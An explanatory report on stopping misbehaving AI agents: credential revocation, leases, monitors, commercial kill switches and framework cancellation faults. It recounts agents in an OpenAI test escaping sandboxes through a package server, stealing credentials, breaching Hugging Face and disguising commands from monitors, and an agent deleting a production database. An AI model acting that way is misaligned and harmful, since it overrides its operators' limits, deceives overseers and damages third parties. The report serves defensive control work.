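Hugging Face lost most of its time before it noticed the intrusion. Data first leaked early on a Saturday, and the company locked the agents out on Monday. In between, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models sifting its security data found a pattern across several signals. The company has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a person within minutes on any day of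 the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay. A response on Saturday morning would have come before the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's systems, at 16:07.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used an open model on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

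On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack, and realised that the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation. If the companies had shared their findings on 13 July, OpenAI could have stopped the tests six days earlier, before the damage of 19 July.

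Identifying and stopping the leading agents would not have been enough to end the attack. The eleven agents that METR lists as its most important coordinators had all stopped by early on 12 July. The investigators think an outside process killed them and many others at once, but could not establish the cause. The remaining agents still collected credentials from servers in four cloud regions that afternoon and downloaded source code that night.

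#### A deadline for deciding

After the incident, OpenAI set a 30-minute deadline for responding to severe alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. It expects the staff who receive an alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within that time that the alert is false. Doubt should now lead to a pause, whereas on 27 June the test continued. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

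On 19 July, the agents reached the password store more than two and a half hours after the alert, so a 30-minute limit would probably have stopped the runs first. Its effect on 27 June is less certain. The staff had established that the scanning was real, so under a strict reading of the rule they would have had to pause the test. But someone who considers the behaviour harmless may record it as a false alarm, and the test would then continue.

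OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own estimate, made after it knew what to look for. An extra day's warning might not have been enough either, since staff had two weeks' warning in June.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated software caused a similar emergency long before AI agents. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, began using new code in the system that sent its orders to the market. A technician had installed the code on only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still contained a disused function, which the new orders activated. That function kept sending orders to the market without recording that it had already filled the customers' requests.

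According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order of October 2013, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than 460 million dollars, or about ten million dollars for each minute the fault lasted.

Before trading opened that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error connected with the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Once trading began, the unwanted shares built up in an account that collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares had come from.

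Staff suspected the new code and tried to fix the problem by removing it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had the old function, so they began to send unwanted orders too.

Once trading began, staff spent most of the time identifying the fault, which a well-placed switch could have made unnecessary. They had to know which server and which code were at fault to repair the system, but they could have blocked every order leaving it knowing only that the orders came from Knight. Such a switch would have saved money only if someone had been willing to halt all of the firm's trading through that system before understanding the problem. At the average rate of loss, ten minutes of diagnosis would have cost the firm about $100 million, even if the switch then worked instantly.

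The account also had a $2 million limit on its total position. But Knight had not connected it to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure, and the position grew to several billion dollars.

### Automatic triggers

Some harm happens before a person can respond. News reports in 2026 described an AI agent that deleted a company's production database in nine seconds. Nobody can notice a fault, identify the agent and reach a decision in that time, so a faster switch would not have helped. If the deletion was a single command, an automatic alarm would also have come too late, and only a component that refused the command or held it for review could have prevented the deletion.

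When harm builds up over minutes, software can give the stop order. It can use several kinds of trigger:

- A spending cap stops the agent once it has spent a set amount.
- An action count stops it after a set number of refunds, messages or deletions in a given period.
- An error rate stops it when too many of its requests fail, because it may be attempting things it has no permission to do.
- A canary credential is a fake key with no legitimate use, left where a straying agent might find it. Any attempt to use the key raises the alarm.

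There were chances to use some of these during the Hugging Face attack. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through OpenAI's rebuilt package server failed, 35 hours before one succeeded. A trigger that reacted to three errors would have caught them, but across tens of thousands of agents it would also have reacted to many ordinary mistakes.

A canary might have worked better. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face keys in a public dataset and checked whether they were valid. If one had been a canary, its owner would have received an alert the day before the first leak, but still would not have known who was running the agent. Canaries also don't help with an agent like the shop's, which issues wrong refunds using its own valid key.

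#### Missed alarms and false alarms

Any trigger based on a count has to balance false alarms against late or missed detection. Suppose legitimate refund requests arrive independently, averaging six an hour, and the shop counts refunds in successive ten-minute periods. One fault produces a wrong refund every five seconds, and another produces one every five minutes. We can use these rates to calculate how the threshold affects both errors.

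| Refunds in ten minutes that trigger a stop | False alarms | Wrong refunds before a stop, fast fault | Wrong refunds before a stop, slow fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One every two days | About 5 | About 11 on average |
| 8 | One every two years | About 8 | About 170 on average |

The higher threshold is clearly better for the fast fault, because it almost eliminates false alarms while allowing only three more refunds. But it takes an average of 14 hours to detect the slow fault. The shop could add a second count over a whole day, which would expose the slow fault better than another ten-minute threshold. False alarms interrupt work, and staff who receive one every two days may also come to ignore them, as Knight's staff ignored their e-mails.

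#### Groups of agents

Like a rate limit, a threshold set for each agent can miss what a group does in total. Twenty agents that each issued four refunds in ten minutes would all stay below a threshold of five but together issue 80. The agents on OpenAI's message board posted an average of about 60 messages and files each over five days. That rate need not look suspicious in a single agent, although some posted far more. One agent found keys and posted them, and others used them, so no single agent's record contained the whole attack.

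The group was easier to see at the server that all the agents shared. Their combined traffic brought it down on 4 July, and the outage led OpenAI to discover the compromise, which staff had not recognised from the alert a week earlier. The server's capacity had acted as an accidental group threshold. A deliberate threshold would count requests at each shared service and trigger well before the service fails. The shop could similarly count all refunds from its account at the payment company, whichever agent requests them.

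Operators can also use shared causes to decide where to watch more closely. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. A time limit on tasks without progress might have stopped many agents before they joined, though it would also have ended some honest attempts at hard problems.

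#### Models that monitor agents

Counting an agent's actions does not reveal every fault. Forty refunds in a day may be normal or may be thefts, and the customers' complaints show which. Companies therefore use a second model to read an agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI tried its review model, which checks actions that need special permission, on records of the Hugging Face attack. It reports that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and gives no false-alarm rate, so they do not show how often the model would interrupt harmless work.

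A monitor also depends on accurate records. METR found that agents successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, by making one command appear in place of another. All the cases it saw were small in scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its own monitors see. Even so, a trigger is safer if it relies on records the agent cannot write to, such as the payment company's list of refunds.

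### Limits that need no detection

These cases support the objection that a fast kill switch doesn't solve the hard part, which is knowing which agent to stop. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board, and no one at the company had connected them with Hugging Face. A shorter revocation delay would not have helped anyone identify the agents to stop.

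Responders can save some of this time by stopping a whole group without first identifying which members are at fault. In July OpenAI eventually blocked ExploitGym altogether. This also stopped the work of every harmless agent in the test, a loss that is easier to accept in an experiment than in a shop's customer service.

Hard limits go further because they work even if no one notices a fault. Suppose the payment company refuses all refunds from the shop's agents beyond 1,000 euros a day. If the agents had issued no other refunds that day, the 25th wrong refund would have reached the limit at 9:58:40, 20 seconds before the supervisor noticed the fault. Knight's position limit could have worked the same way if the firm had made it block orders.

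A hold on effects lacks this advantage, because someone still has to order a stop before the hold ends. A five-minute hold would not have stopped behaviour that OpenAI's staff had known about for two weeks.

Hard limits work only if the agent cannot get around them. OpenAI's sandboxes were meant to be such a limit, since they blocked agents' direct internet access whether or not anyone was watching. But the agents went through the package server, which the block did not cover, so complete mediation failed. A refund limit at the payment company is more robust because every refund has to pass through that company, but it does not restrict e-mails or other ways of giving away money, such as discount codes.

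The shop also has to decide what to do once the limit is reached. Honest customers will be waiting for refunds, and staff will feel pressure to raise the limit. To raise it safely, they have to diagnose which agent was at fault and why, which the limit had let them postpone. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July without such a diagnosis, and its agents were back on the internet by the next day.

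## Cutting off credentials and network access

After the supervisor gives the stop order, the shop's agent can keep issuing refunds until the payment company refuses its credential. In the example, the mail provider refuses it after two seconds and the payment company after ten minutes. Real services differ at least as much, mainly because they check credentials in different ways. A team can find out in advance how each provider does it.

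### How a service checks a credential

So far the shop's agent has used a key that stays valid until someone revokes it. Many services instead accept temporary credentials called tokens. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for tokens, the harness proves its identity to an issuer, which gives it an access token granting specific permissions for a limited time. The harness sends this token with every request, and the service must determine whether it is still valid.

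Some services decide locally whether to admit a request. They accept self-contained tokens, which contain the agent's name, its permissions, the expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. The service verifies the signature with a public key it already has, checks the expiry time and admits the request. This is fast, and it works even when the issuer is offline. But because the service never contacts the issuer, it keeps accepting a revoked token until the token expires. If a token is revoked with an hour left, the agent can keep using the service for that hour.

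Other services check a token with the issuer every time it is used. RFC 7662, *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (2015), standardises this check. The service sends the token to the issuer, which reports whether it is active. Once the issuer revokes a token, the next request that uses it fails. Every action requires an extra message, and when the issuer is offline, the service must either reject every token or accept tokens unchecked. The standard allows services to cache responses to reduce traffic, but a service that caches each response for 60 seconds may accept a revoked token for up to 60 seconds.

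Access tokens often last about an hour. The issuer can also give the harness a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens, so that the harness doesn't have to log in again each time. Revoking the refresh token stops the harness from getting new access tokens, but services that check tokens locally will still accept the current one until it expires. If access tokens last 60 minutes and the stop order comes at a random moment, the agent has 30 minutes of access left on average. The shop has to plan for 60, because the harness may have renewed its token just before the order.

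RFC 7009, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (2013), defines the message that revokes a token. It requires issuers to support revocation of refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. The issuer accepts the message only from the program that received the token, so the harness can revoke its own tokens this way, but the supervisor needs the issuer's administration tools. The issuer also reports success when it doesn't recognise the token, because an unknown token is useless anyway. If the harness sends a truncated token by mistake, it is therefore told that the revocation succeeded, while the real token keeps working.

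The standard also does not specify how a service that checks tokens locally should be notified of a revocation. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that these protocols establish only technical authorisation, so a refused token does not settle whether the agent still had legal authority to act for the shop.

### Notifying the services

An issuer can close this gap by notifying services of revocations as they happen. Microsoft calls its method continuous access evaluation. Services such as Exchange Online and Teams subscribe to certain events at the issuer, Microsoft Entra ID. When the issuer notifies them of an event, they stop accepting the affected tokens. Microsoft says that before it introduced this method, users could by default keep using Microsoft 365 for up to an hour after an administrator revoked their access.

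The new method is faster, but its speed varies. Microsoft aims for a near-real-time response but warns that it may take up to 15 minutes because events take time to spread. Rules about network location take effect instantly, presumably because the service can check the address of each request directly.

Microsoft designed the method around human users and began with five events: an administrator disables or deletes the account, someone changes the password, someone turns on multi-factor authentication, an administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens, or the system detects a higher risk that an attacker controls the account. Issuing wrong refunds is not one of these events, so to stop an agent that does this, the supervisor has to trigger an event the services recognise, for instance by disabling the agent's account.

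The method can also interrupt software during a task. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation* describes an option for a program that copies account data out of Entra ID. With the option on, a long copying operation fails if someone disables or deletes the program's identity partway through. Not every service supports the method. Within Power Platform, Microsoft's tools for building business applications, Microsoft lists support only for the Dataverse database.

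Notification makes the usual delay in cutting off access much shorter, but it makes the worst case much longer. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that tokens issued under this method can last up to 28 hours, compared with the usual 60 to 90 minutes. Microsoft reasons that the expiry time matters less now that events end access, and that longer tokens keep applications running more smoothly. But if an event fails to reach a service, the token's expiry is the remaining safeguard, and it may be more than a day away.

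### Delays that providers document

In Google Cloud, an administrator can remove an agent's access by editing a policy or by removing the agent from a group that has access. A policy edit typically takes effect in two minutes but may take seven or longer, according to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*. According to an older version of that page, group changes can take hours, and removing a member generally takes longer than adding one. A team that measured the delay by granting access to a test agent would therefore underestimate how long removal takes. During an incident, a policy that denies the agent access is a better choice than a group change.

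Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, sells a product called Okta for AI Agents with a feature it calls a kill switch. The switch is manual, according to an Okta support page. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issues its tokens. After all three steps, the agent can't obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens stay valid until they expire unless the administrator revokes them. Even then, a service that checks tokens locally may still accept them.

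None of these companies pays the shop's refunds, but a similar delay at the shop would let the faulty agent keep issuing one refund every five seconds.

| How access ends | Delay | Wrong refunds in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud policy change | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or longer | 24, possibly 84 or more |
| Microsoft event reaches the service | Near real time, up to 15 minutes | Up to 180 |
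| Ordinary Microsoft token expires | 60 to 90 minutes | 720 to 1,080 |
| Long-lived Microsoft token expires because no event arrived | Up to 28 hours | Up to 20,160 |
| Google Cloud group change | Several minutes, possibly hours | 720 for each hour |
| Okta agent disabled, tokens not revoked | Until the tokens expire | Depends on their lifetime |

The table also shows how hard it is to get a firm maximum from a provider. "Possibly 7 minutes or longer" is not an upper limit, so the shop can't use it as the revocation delay in a guarantee about residual effects. It can use the token's expiry time, because a service that enforces expiry refuses the token at that moment even if the provider's events arrive late or not at all. A short token lifetime is therefore useful even when the provider also sends events.

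### Changes that arrive in the wrong order

A large service keeps copies of its permission lists in many data centres. A change reaches them at different times, and changes can even take effect in the wrong order. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres, Burrows and colleagues, 2019), a paper on the system that checks permissions for Google services such as Drive and YouTube, calls this the "new enemy" problem. In one of its examples, Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may read a document, then asks Charlie to add new material to it. If Bob's next request reaches a server that has the new material but an old copy of the list, Bob can read the new material even though Charlie added it after Alice removed Bob's access.

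The same thing could happen after a stop. Suppose the supervisor removes the agent's access to a shared folder, and a colleague then saves a list of affected customers there, with their bank details. If the agent then reaches a server that still has the old permissions, it can read the list. Staff responding to an incident quickly write a lot of sensitive material, including new passwords and plans for containing the agent, and they may save it where the agent was working.

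Zanzibar prevents this by giving each version of a document a stamp that records when it was saved. When Bob asks to read the document, the application sends the stamp with the permission check, and Zanzibar must use a copy of the access list at least as recent as the stamp. Alice removed Bob before Charlie saved the new material, so any copy at least as recent as that save includes Bob's removal. The method depends on timestamps that put events in the right order across data centres, which Google gets from a database that tracks the possible error in its clocks.

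The stamp protects only what people write after the list changes. For older versions of a document, Zanzibar may use a slightly outdated list, so Bob might briefly be able to reread what he could read before. That does little harm when the only action is reading, but a delay of a few seconds matters if an agent can delete the document. Zanzibar therefore checks the latest list before anyone changes a document, which is slower. A shop choosing a provider should ask whether the provider also checks changes more strictly than reads.

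Many providers don't offer such stamps. Staff can then save sensitive material in a new location that the agent never had access to, or wait until the longest plausible delay has passed before using the old location.

### Leases and the dead man's switch

Revoking authority requires a message to get through, but authority granted by a lease ends on its own unless someone renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989) introduced the idea in *Leases*, a paper on file servers. A server let each workstation rely on its own copy of a file for a fixed period, during which the server wouldn't change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashed, the server waited for the lease to run out and then made the change, without having to reach the crashed machine. In their measurements and calculations, short leases were enough for good performance.

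Machines with a dead man's switch work in a similar way. They stop when the operator lets go of a control, so nobody has to notice that the operator has collapsed and order a stop. A train's brakes come on if the driver releases a handle or pedal, and walk-behind lawn mowers sold in the United States must stop their blades within three seconds after the user releases the control.

Suppose the payment company accepts the shop's agent only with a lease that lasts ten seconds. The shop's renewal service extends the lease for as long as the agent is in good standing. In the worst case, it does so an instant before the supervisor gives the stop order at 10:00:00. The lease then runs until 10:00:10. If the payment company's clock is one second slow, the company accepts refunds until 10:00:11. The longest possible revocation delay is the length of the lease plus the clock error:

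R ≤ L + ε

An inaccurate clock at the payment company adds to the delay only if it runs slow. A fast clock makes the company refuse the agent early, which interrupts legitimate work but lets no extra refunds through.

This works without sending a stop order to the payment company. With automatic renewal, the order has to reach only the renewal service, which the shop runs itself. The shop can remove even that step by requiring a regular signal from the supervisor for each renewal. The leases then run out without an order if the supervisor loses the network connection or falls ill, and the delay counts from the last renewal.

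#### Conditions for the time limit

The limit holds only if the payment company fails closed, rejecting expired leases even when it can't reach the renewal service and would lose business. The company must also check the lease for every refund. Some systems check a credential only when a program opens a connection and then accept whatever comes through it, so an agent with an open connection could keep working for hours after its lease expired.

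A program that renews every lease unconditionally keeps the leases valid even when nobody is watching the agents. Railways have had a similar problem. In 2003 the driver of a train near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack, and his body kept the safety pedal pressed, so the train did not brake automatically. Modern trains therefore also require the driver to respond to a signal at intervals, and brake if no response comes. The shop could require an employee to confirm once an hour that the agents should continue, but then it needs someone awake at night, and an employee who confirms 20 times without incident may start confirming without checking.

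#### What short leases cost

With 10,000 agents on ten-second leases, the renewal service has to handle at least 1,000 renewals a second. Agents have to renew before their leases expire, and if they renew halfway through, the rate doubles to 2,000. Giving each agent a separate lease for each provider multiplies the rate again. Even so, leases can require fewer messages than asking an issuer about every action, which would take 10,000 messages a second if each agent acted once a second.

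| Length of lease | Minimum renewals per second for 10,000 agents | Wrong refunds by one agent before the lease ends |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 minute | 167 | 12 |
| 10 minutes | 17 | 120 |
| 1 hour | 3 | 720 |

The greater drawback is that the agents depend on the renewal service. If it fails for ten seconds, all 10,000 agents lose their authority, including those in the middle of useful work. When it recovers, they may all try to renew at once and overload it. Longer leases would carry the agents through a longer outage, but would also give a faulty agent the same extra time. No lease length can keep the other agents running through a one-minute outage and also stop a faulty agent within ten seconds.

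The shop can ease this conflict by giving different actions leases of different lengths. It could set a ten-second lease for refunds and an hour-long lease for reading the product catalogue. An outage would then stop refunds quickly, but the agent could still answer customers' questions about lamps.

### Blocking the network

The shop can also block the connections over which the agent uses its credentials, without revoking the credentials themselves. The shop controls its own network, so it can do this without the payment company's help. If it blocks the agent's server at 10:00:02, the payment company's ten-minute delay no longer matters for anything that server sends.

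But the payment company still accepts the credential. The helper from the earlier example runs on another firm's server, so if it has a copy of the key, it can keep paying refunds, as can anyone who has stolen the key. Many firewalls also apply a new rule only to new connections, so staff have to close the existing ones as well. A network block is therefore most useful as a fast first step that restricts the agent while slower revocations take effect.

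A network block is much stronger if the agent never has the credential. OpenShell, a free program from NVIDIA, runs agents in sandboxes. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*, the agent has no network path except through a supervising program, and it can use outside services without seeing the credentials for them. Such an agent has no payment key to copy to a helper. To stop its refunds, the shop only has to have the supervising program refuse them, so the delay depends on the shop's own software rather than the payment company. This is an early form of an effect gate. It works only while the agent can't bypass the supervising program or take it over, as OpenAI's agents took over the package server.

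#### Quarantine in hardware

An agent that breaks out of its sandbox can reach software on the same machine. NVIDIA (2026) cites recent reports of agents that escaped their test environments and in some cases misreported what they had done, and argues that agents need independent controls. In September 2026, the company launched NVIDIA Sentry to provide them. Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. In NVIDIA's design, this processor sits on the server's only path to the model.

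NVIDIA says Sentry monitors an agent in two ways. A gateway inspects the traffic between the agent and the outside world and enforces rules on it, and a second component examines the memory of the environment in which the agent runs. Neither depends on the agent's own account of its actions. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross the boundary the software sets.

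On its product page, NVIDIA claims that Sentry can quarantine agents "in milliseconds". HotHardware found few details on what this means. If the figure counts only from when Sentry has identified a threat, it leaves out the time needed to identify it. According to an archived version of NVIDIA's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation*, the memory scanner pauses between scans for a time the operator sets in milliseconds, seconds or minutes. With a one-minute pause, a threat visible only in memory could go unseen for a minute, even if the quarantine itself then took five milliseconds.

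Millisecond speed also helps only when software triggers the cutoff, since a human supervisor who needs 200 seconds to notice and decide gains almost nothing from it. It could matter for an agent like the one that deleted a database in nine seconds, if Sentry detects the deletion as a breach of its rules. Sentry might miss it if the agent sends a permitted command to the wrong database, because the command could look normal.

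Cutting the path to the model, like ending the model's output, prevents new actions but doesn't stop programs the agent has already started, so the operator also has to end those programs or block their connections. Many companies also can't use Sentry, which runs only on NVIDIA's own servers, according to HotHardware.

### What commercial kill switches do

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, announced an "AI Kill Switch" in November 2026. The company promises in its press release that a defender can stop a misbehaving agent where it runs, keep it from restarting and cut off its access to the defender's network. An authorised administrator triggers the switch, and a log records each action. CrowdStrike says that the switch is available immediately and that it stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", meaning the computer where the agent runs.

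The product page is more specific. It describes a switch that cuts off access to chosen AI models and providers at a gateway, a central point through which a company routes its AI traffic. CrowdStrike has not yet added the ability to stop agents by type. DQ Channels, a trade publication, likewise reports that CrowdStrike plans to add the ability to end agents on the endpoint next. In the shop's case, a supervisor could use the gateway to cut off the model that the refund agent runs on. That would also disable every other agent that uses the same model through the gateway, but it wouldn't stop an agent that reaches the model by another route. CrowdStrike gives no figure for how long the cutoff takes.

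The product is also very new. In September, SiliconANGLE asked Shipley, a CrowdStrike executive, whether the company had a kill switch for rogue agents. He said it did not, at least not in the form customers might expect.

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company Mitiga, accepts that a switch is useful but doubts that it solves the main problem. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, he compares it to a brake, because the driver still has to know when to press it. He says that knowing which agent to stop in time is harder. Mitiga works in the same market, but the attack on Hugging Face supports his view.

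Okta's support page is more useful to a buyer than NVIDIA's or CrowdStrike's announcement because it lists what the administrator has to do and what keeps working afterwards. It also says that neither policy violations nor unusual behaviour will trigger the switch. Okta plans to add automatic triggers. Until then, it advises customers who need a fast response to set up their own alerts and written instructions for staff.

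| Product | What the maker documents | What it claims or plans |
|---|---|---|
| Okta for AI Agents | An administrator disables three components by hand and revokes existing tokens separately | Automatic triggers, planned |
| CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch | An administrator cuts off chosen models and providers at a gateway | Stopping agents by type and on the endpoint, planned |
| NVIDIA Sentry | Separate hardware inspects an agent's traffic and enforces rules on it | Quarantine in milliseconds |

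TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists similar products from Straiker, which can suspend a single agent or revoke its access to particular tools, and JetStream Security, which can disable one agent without disturbing others. Trust3 AI's switch can also act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold. These descriptions also omit the delay. A buyer would need to know how long each outside service keeps accepting the agent after someone uses the switch, but the seller may not know, because the delay depends on services it doesn't control.

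### How fast companies say they can revoke access

Gravitee's press release *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (November 2026) reports that only 6% of organisations can revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. Gravitee sells software for managing AI agents, so it benefits if companies believe they lack control over theirs. For the figure, the research firm Opinion Matters surveyed 900 senior technology leaders in October, 600 in the United States and 300 in the United Kingdom. The survey did not time any revocations, so the 6% reflects about 54 people's judgement of their own organisations.

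Surveys from other vendors give quite different results. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, 26% of companies can revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes and 55% within hours. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), produced with a research firm, found that 32% can automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% need hours and manual work. Unlike Gravitee's survey, Cequence's also required respondents to detect the problem, yet five times as many said they could do it in less time.

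Different samples and questions may explain part of the gap. Two respondents at the same company might answer "minutes" if they think of disabling an account in a console, or "hours" if they think of every service that still accepts the agent's tokens. The results are too far apart for any of the surveys to give a reliable estimate of how many companies can stop an agent in time, but in every survey, most companies can't do so within minutes.

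One reason may be that only 17% of Gravitee's respondents said their organisation gives each agent its own identity. When several agents share an identity, a supervisor can't revoke the faulty agent's access without cutting off the others, and so may hesitate to do it. In an interview with IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommended listing all agents, dividing them into small groups and assigning an identity to each workload, so that staff can limit or revoke its access separately. The need seems common, since 58% of Gravitee's respondents said they had already revoked an agent's access during a live incident.

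Cequence also reported that companies had paused or abandoned 31% of their AI agent pilot projects, and that many of these left behind working credentials. Nobody is likely to issue a stop order for a forgotten agent. Leased credentials would expire soon after the project ended, unless a program was still renewing them.

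## Actions already under way when the stop arrives

After the payment company revokes the agent's credential, it refuses the agent's next refund, but it may still pay one it accepted a moment earlier. These in-flight actions are the term q in the bound on residual effects, which the shop set at one refund and three e-mails. In practice, q depends heavily on the framework, a ready-made library for building harnesses. Frameworks have commands that cancel a run, pause it for approval or limit its time. These commands control the framework's own loop, so a tool that the loop has already started may still finish.

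### Why cancelled work carries on

Suppose the refund tool spends four seconds looking up an order before it sends the payment request. The harness can stay responsive during the look-up by running the tool in a worker thread, a second line of execution inside the same program. Python, the language of most agent frameworks discussed here, has no safe way to kill a thread from outside. If the supervisor cancels the run during the look-up, the harness stops waiting for the thread and reports that the run has ended, but the thread still finishes the look-up and sends the payment request.

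Developers can avoid this by writing the tool as asynchronous code, which returns control to the framework whenever it has to wait for something, so the framework can end the tool at its next wait. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing faults in groups of agents, lists how recent framework releases behave. OpenAI's Agents SDK cancels asynchronous tools at their next wait but does not stop synchronous ones, which do not return control while they run. AutoGen, an older Microsoft framework, also lets synchronous tools finish. In JavaScript, even asynchronous tools can keep running, because a program cannot interrupt a promise, the language's standard object for work that finishes later.

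When a time limit expires, the harness may stop waiting for a command without stopping the command itself. In Joshi's only test of this, he gave a command a three-second limit, and the harness reported that it had timed out after three seconds. The command kept running, finished its work and held up the agent for 45 seconds. In the three runs described earlier, where Joshi pressed Ctrl-C and the command kept running despite the abort notice, the harness ended with exit code 0, which programs conventionally use to report success, so a script watching the harness would have recorded a successful run.

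A model can request several tool calls in one reply, and many harnesses run them in parallel. If one call needs approval, the framework may pause only that call, so the others finish while the supervisor is still reading the request.

Some frameworks also repeat work after a pause, because they save progress between steps and restart an interrupted step from its beginning. If that step e-mails the customer and then asks a supervisor for approval, the customer receives the e-mail again after the supervisor approves.

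### Khan's tests of six frameworks

In July 2026 Khan published the fullest measurement of these faults so far. It tests four clauses that an operator might reasonably read into the words "pause", "reject", "resume" and "cancel":

- B1: between a pause for approval and the decision, none of the effects under the operator's control happens.
- B2: an effect that the operator rejects never happens.
- B3: when a run resumes, each effect happens at most once.
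- B4: after the caller has observed a cancellation or timeout, the run has no further effects.

No framework formally guarantees all this. Khan infers the clauses from the commands' names and documentation, such as LangGraph's statement that a developer can pause "graph execution", which suggests that the whole workflow pauses, not just one branch. Khan therefore describes a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves the frameworks' maintainers to decide which mismatches are bugs.

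The tests need no language model because the outcome depends on the framework's own code, and a model would only have added random variation. Each test is a small workflow in which a tool adds a line to a log when a real tool would pass its commit point. Khan defined beforehand what would count as a violation, ran the workflow, and checked when and how often the line appeared. Each result was reproduced in at least three separate environments.

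| Framework | Parallel effect happens during an approval pause | Effect repeats on resume | Effect happens after cancellation | Effect happens after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
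| CrewAI | No approval step before actions | Not tested | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes, but before the framework reports the timeout |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes, even from asynchronous code | Yes |

CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan set one from the surrounding program.

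The differences between the rows suggest that developers can fix much of this. OpenAI's SDK does not allow a time limit on a synchronous tool, so it never reports a timeout that it cannot enforce. Three of the frameworks record finished work and do not repeat it. But every framework failed at least one form of the cancellation test, which is the test closest to a kill switch. The versions date from mid-2026, and later ones may behave differently, although *Airlock* describes the same weakness in a newer release of OpenAI's SDK.

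The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, Khan, who both measured the faults and built a remedy for them. Others can run the test programs without paid access to a model. Public bug reports from users also support some of the findings. A search found six cases of work repeated after a resume and two of runs that continued after cancellation.

### How much an approval pause lets through

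Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out how widespread the approval fault is. Each had three to eight steps, including one approval and one to three effects. LangGraph works in rounds. In each round, it runs every step that is ready and waits for all of them to finish before starting the next.

| Position of the effect | Happened during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the approval, in the same round | 577 of 577 |
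| Parallel to the approval, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

The pause holds back later work, but only after the current round ends. Everything in that round happens before the supervisor can answer, so a quicker rejection would not prevent it. In one demonstration, the tool sent a real web request that arrived 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

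Whether this matters depends on how often models request a consequential action together with something else. Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless look-ups, and ran each task 100 times per model. GPT-4o combined the consequential call with a look-up in 14% of runs, Llama 3.3 in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2%. DeepSeek's V4-flash never did so in 975 runs. The rates differed widely between tasks. On a clean-up task, Llama combined the calls in 90% of the runs that used the consequential tool.

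The next experiment connected four models to LangGraph on three of the tasks that most often produced the pattern.

| Model | Runs | Effect happened during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 300 | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 300 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 300 | 0 |
| All | 1,200 | 215 |

Whenever a model combined the calls, the effect happened during the pause. GPT-4o gave similar results in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 on LangGraph.js.

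The test workflow puts the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another, so the figure of 215 does not count dangerous actions that escaped their own approval. If the shop attaches the approval to the refund tool itself, the refund waits, and only the look-up beside it goes ahead. The experiment shows that pausing one action does not pause the others, which is serious when the others also have effects and have no approval of their own. For example, the agent might request a refund together with an e-mail saying that the money is on its way. The customer would then have the e-mail before the supervisor could reject the refund.

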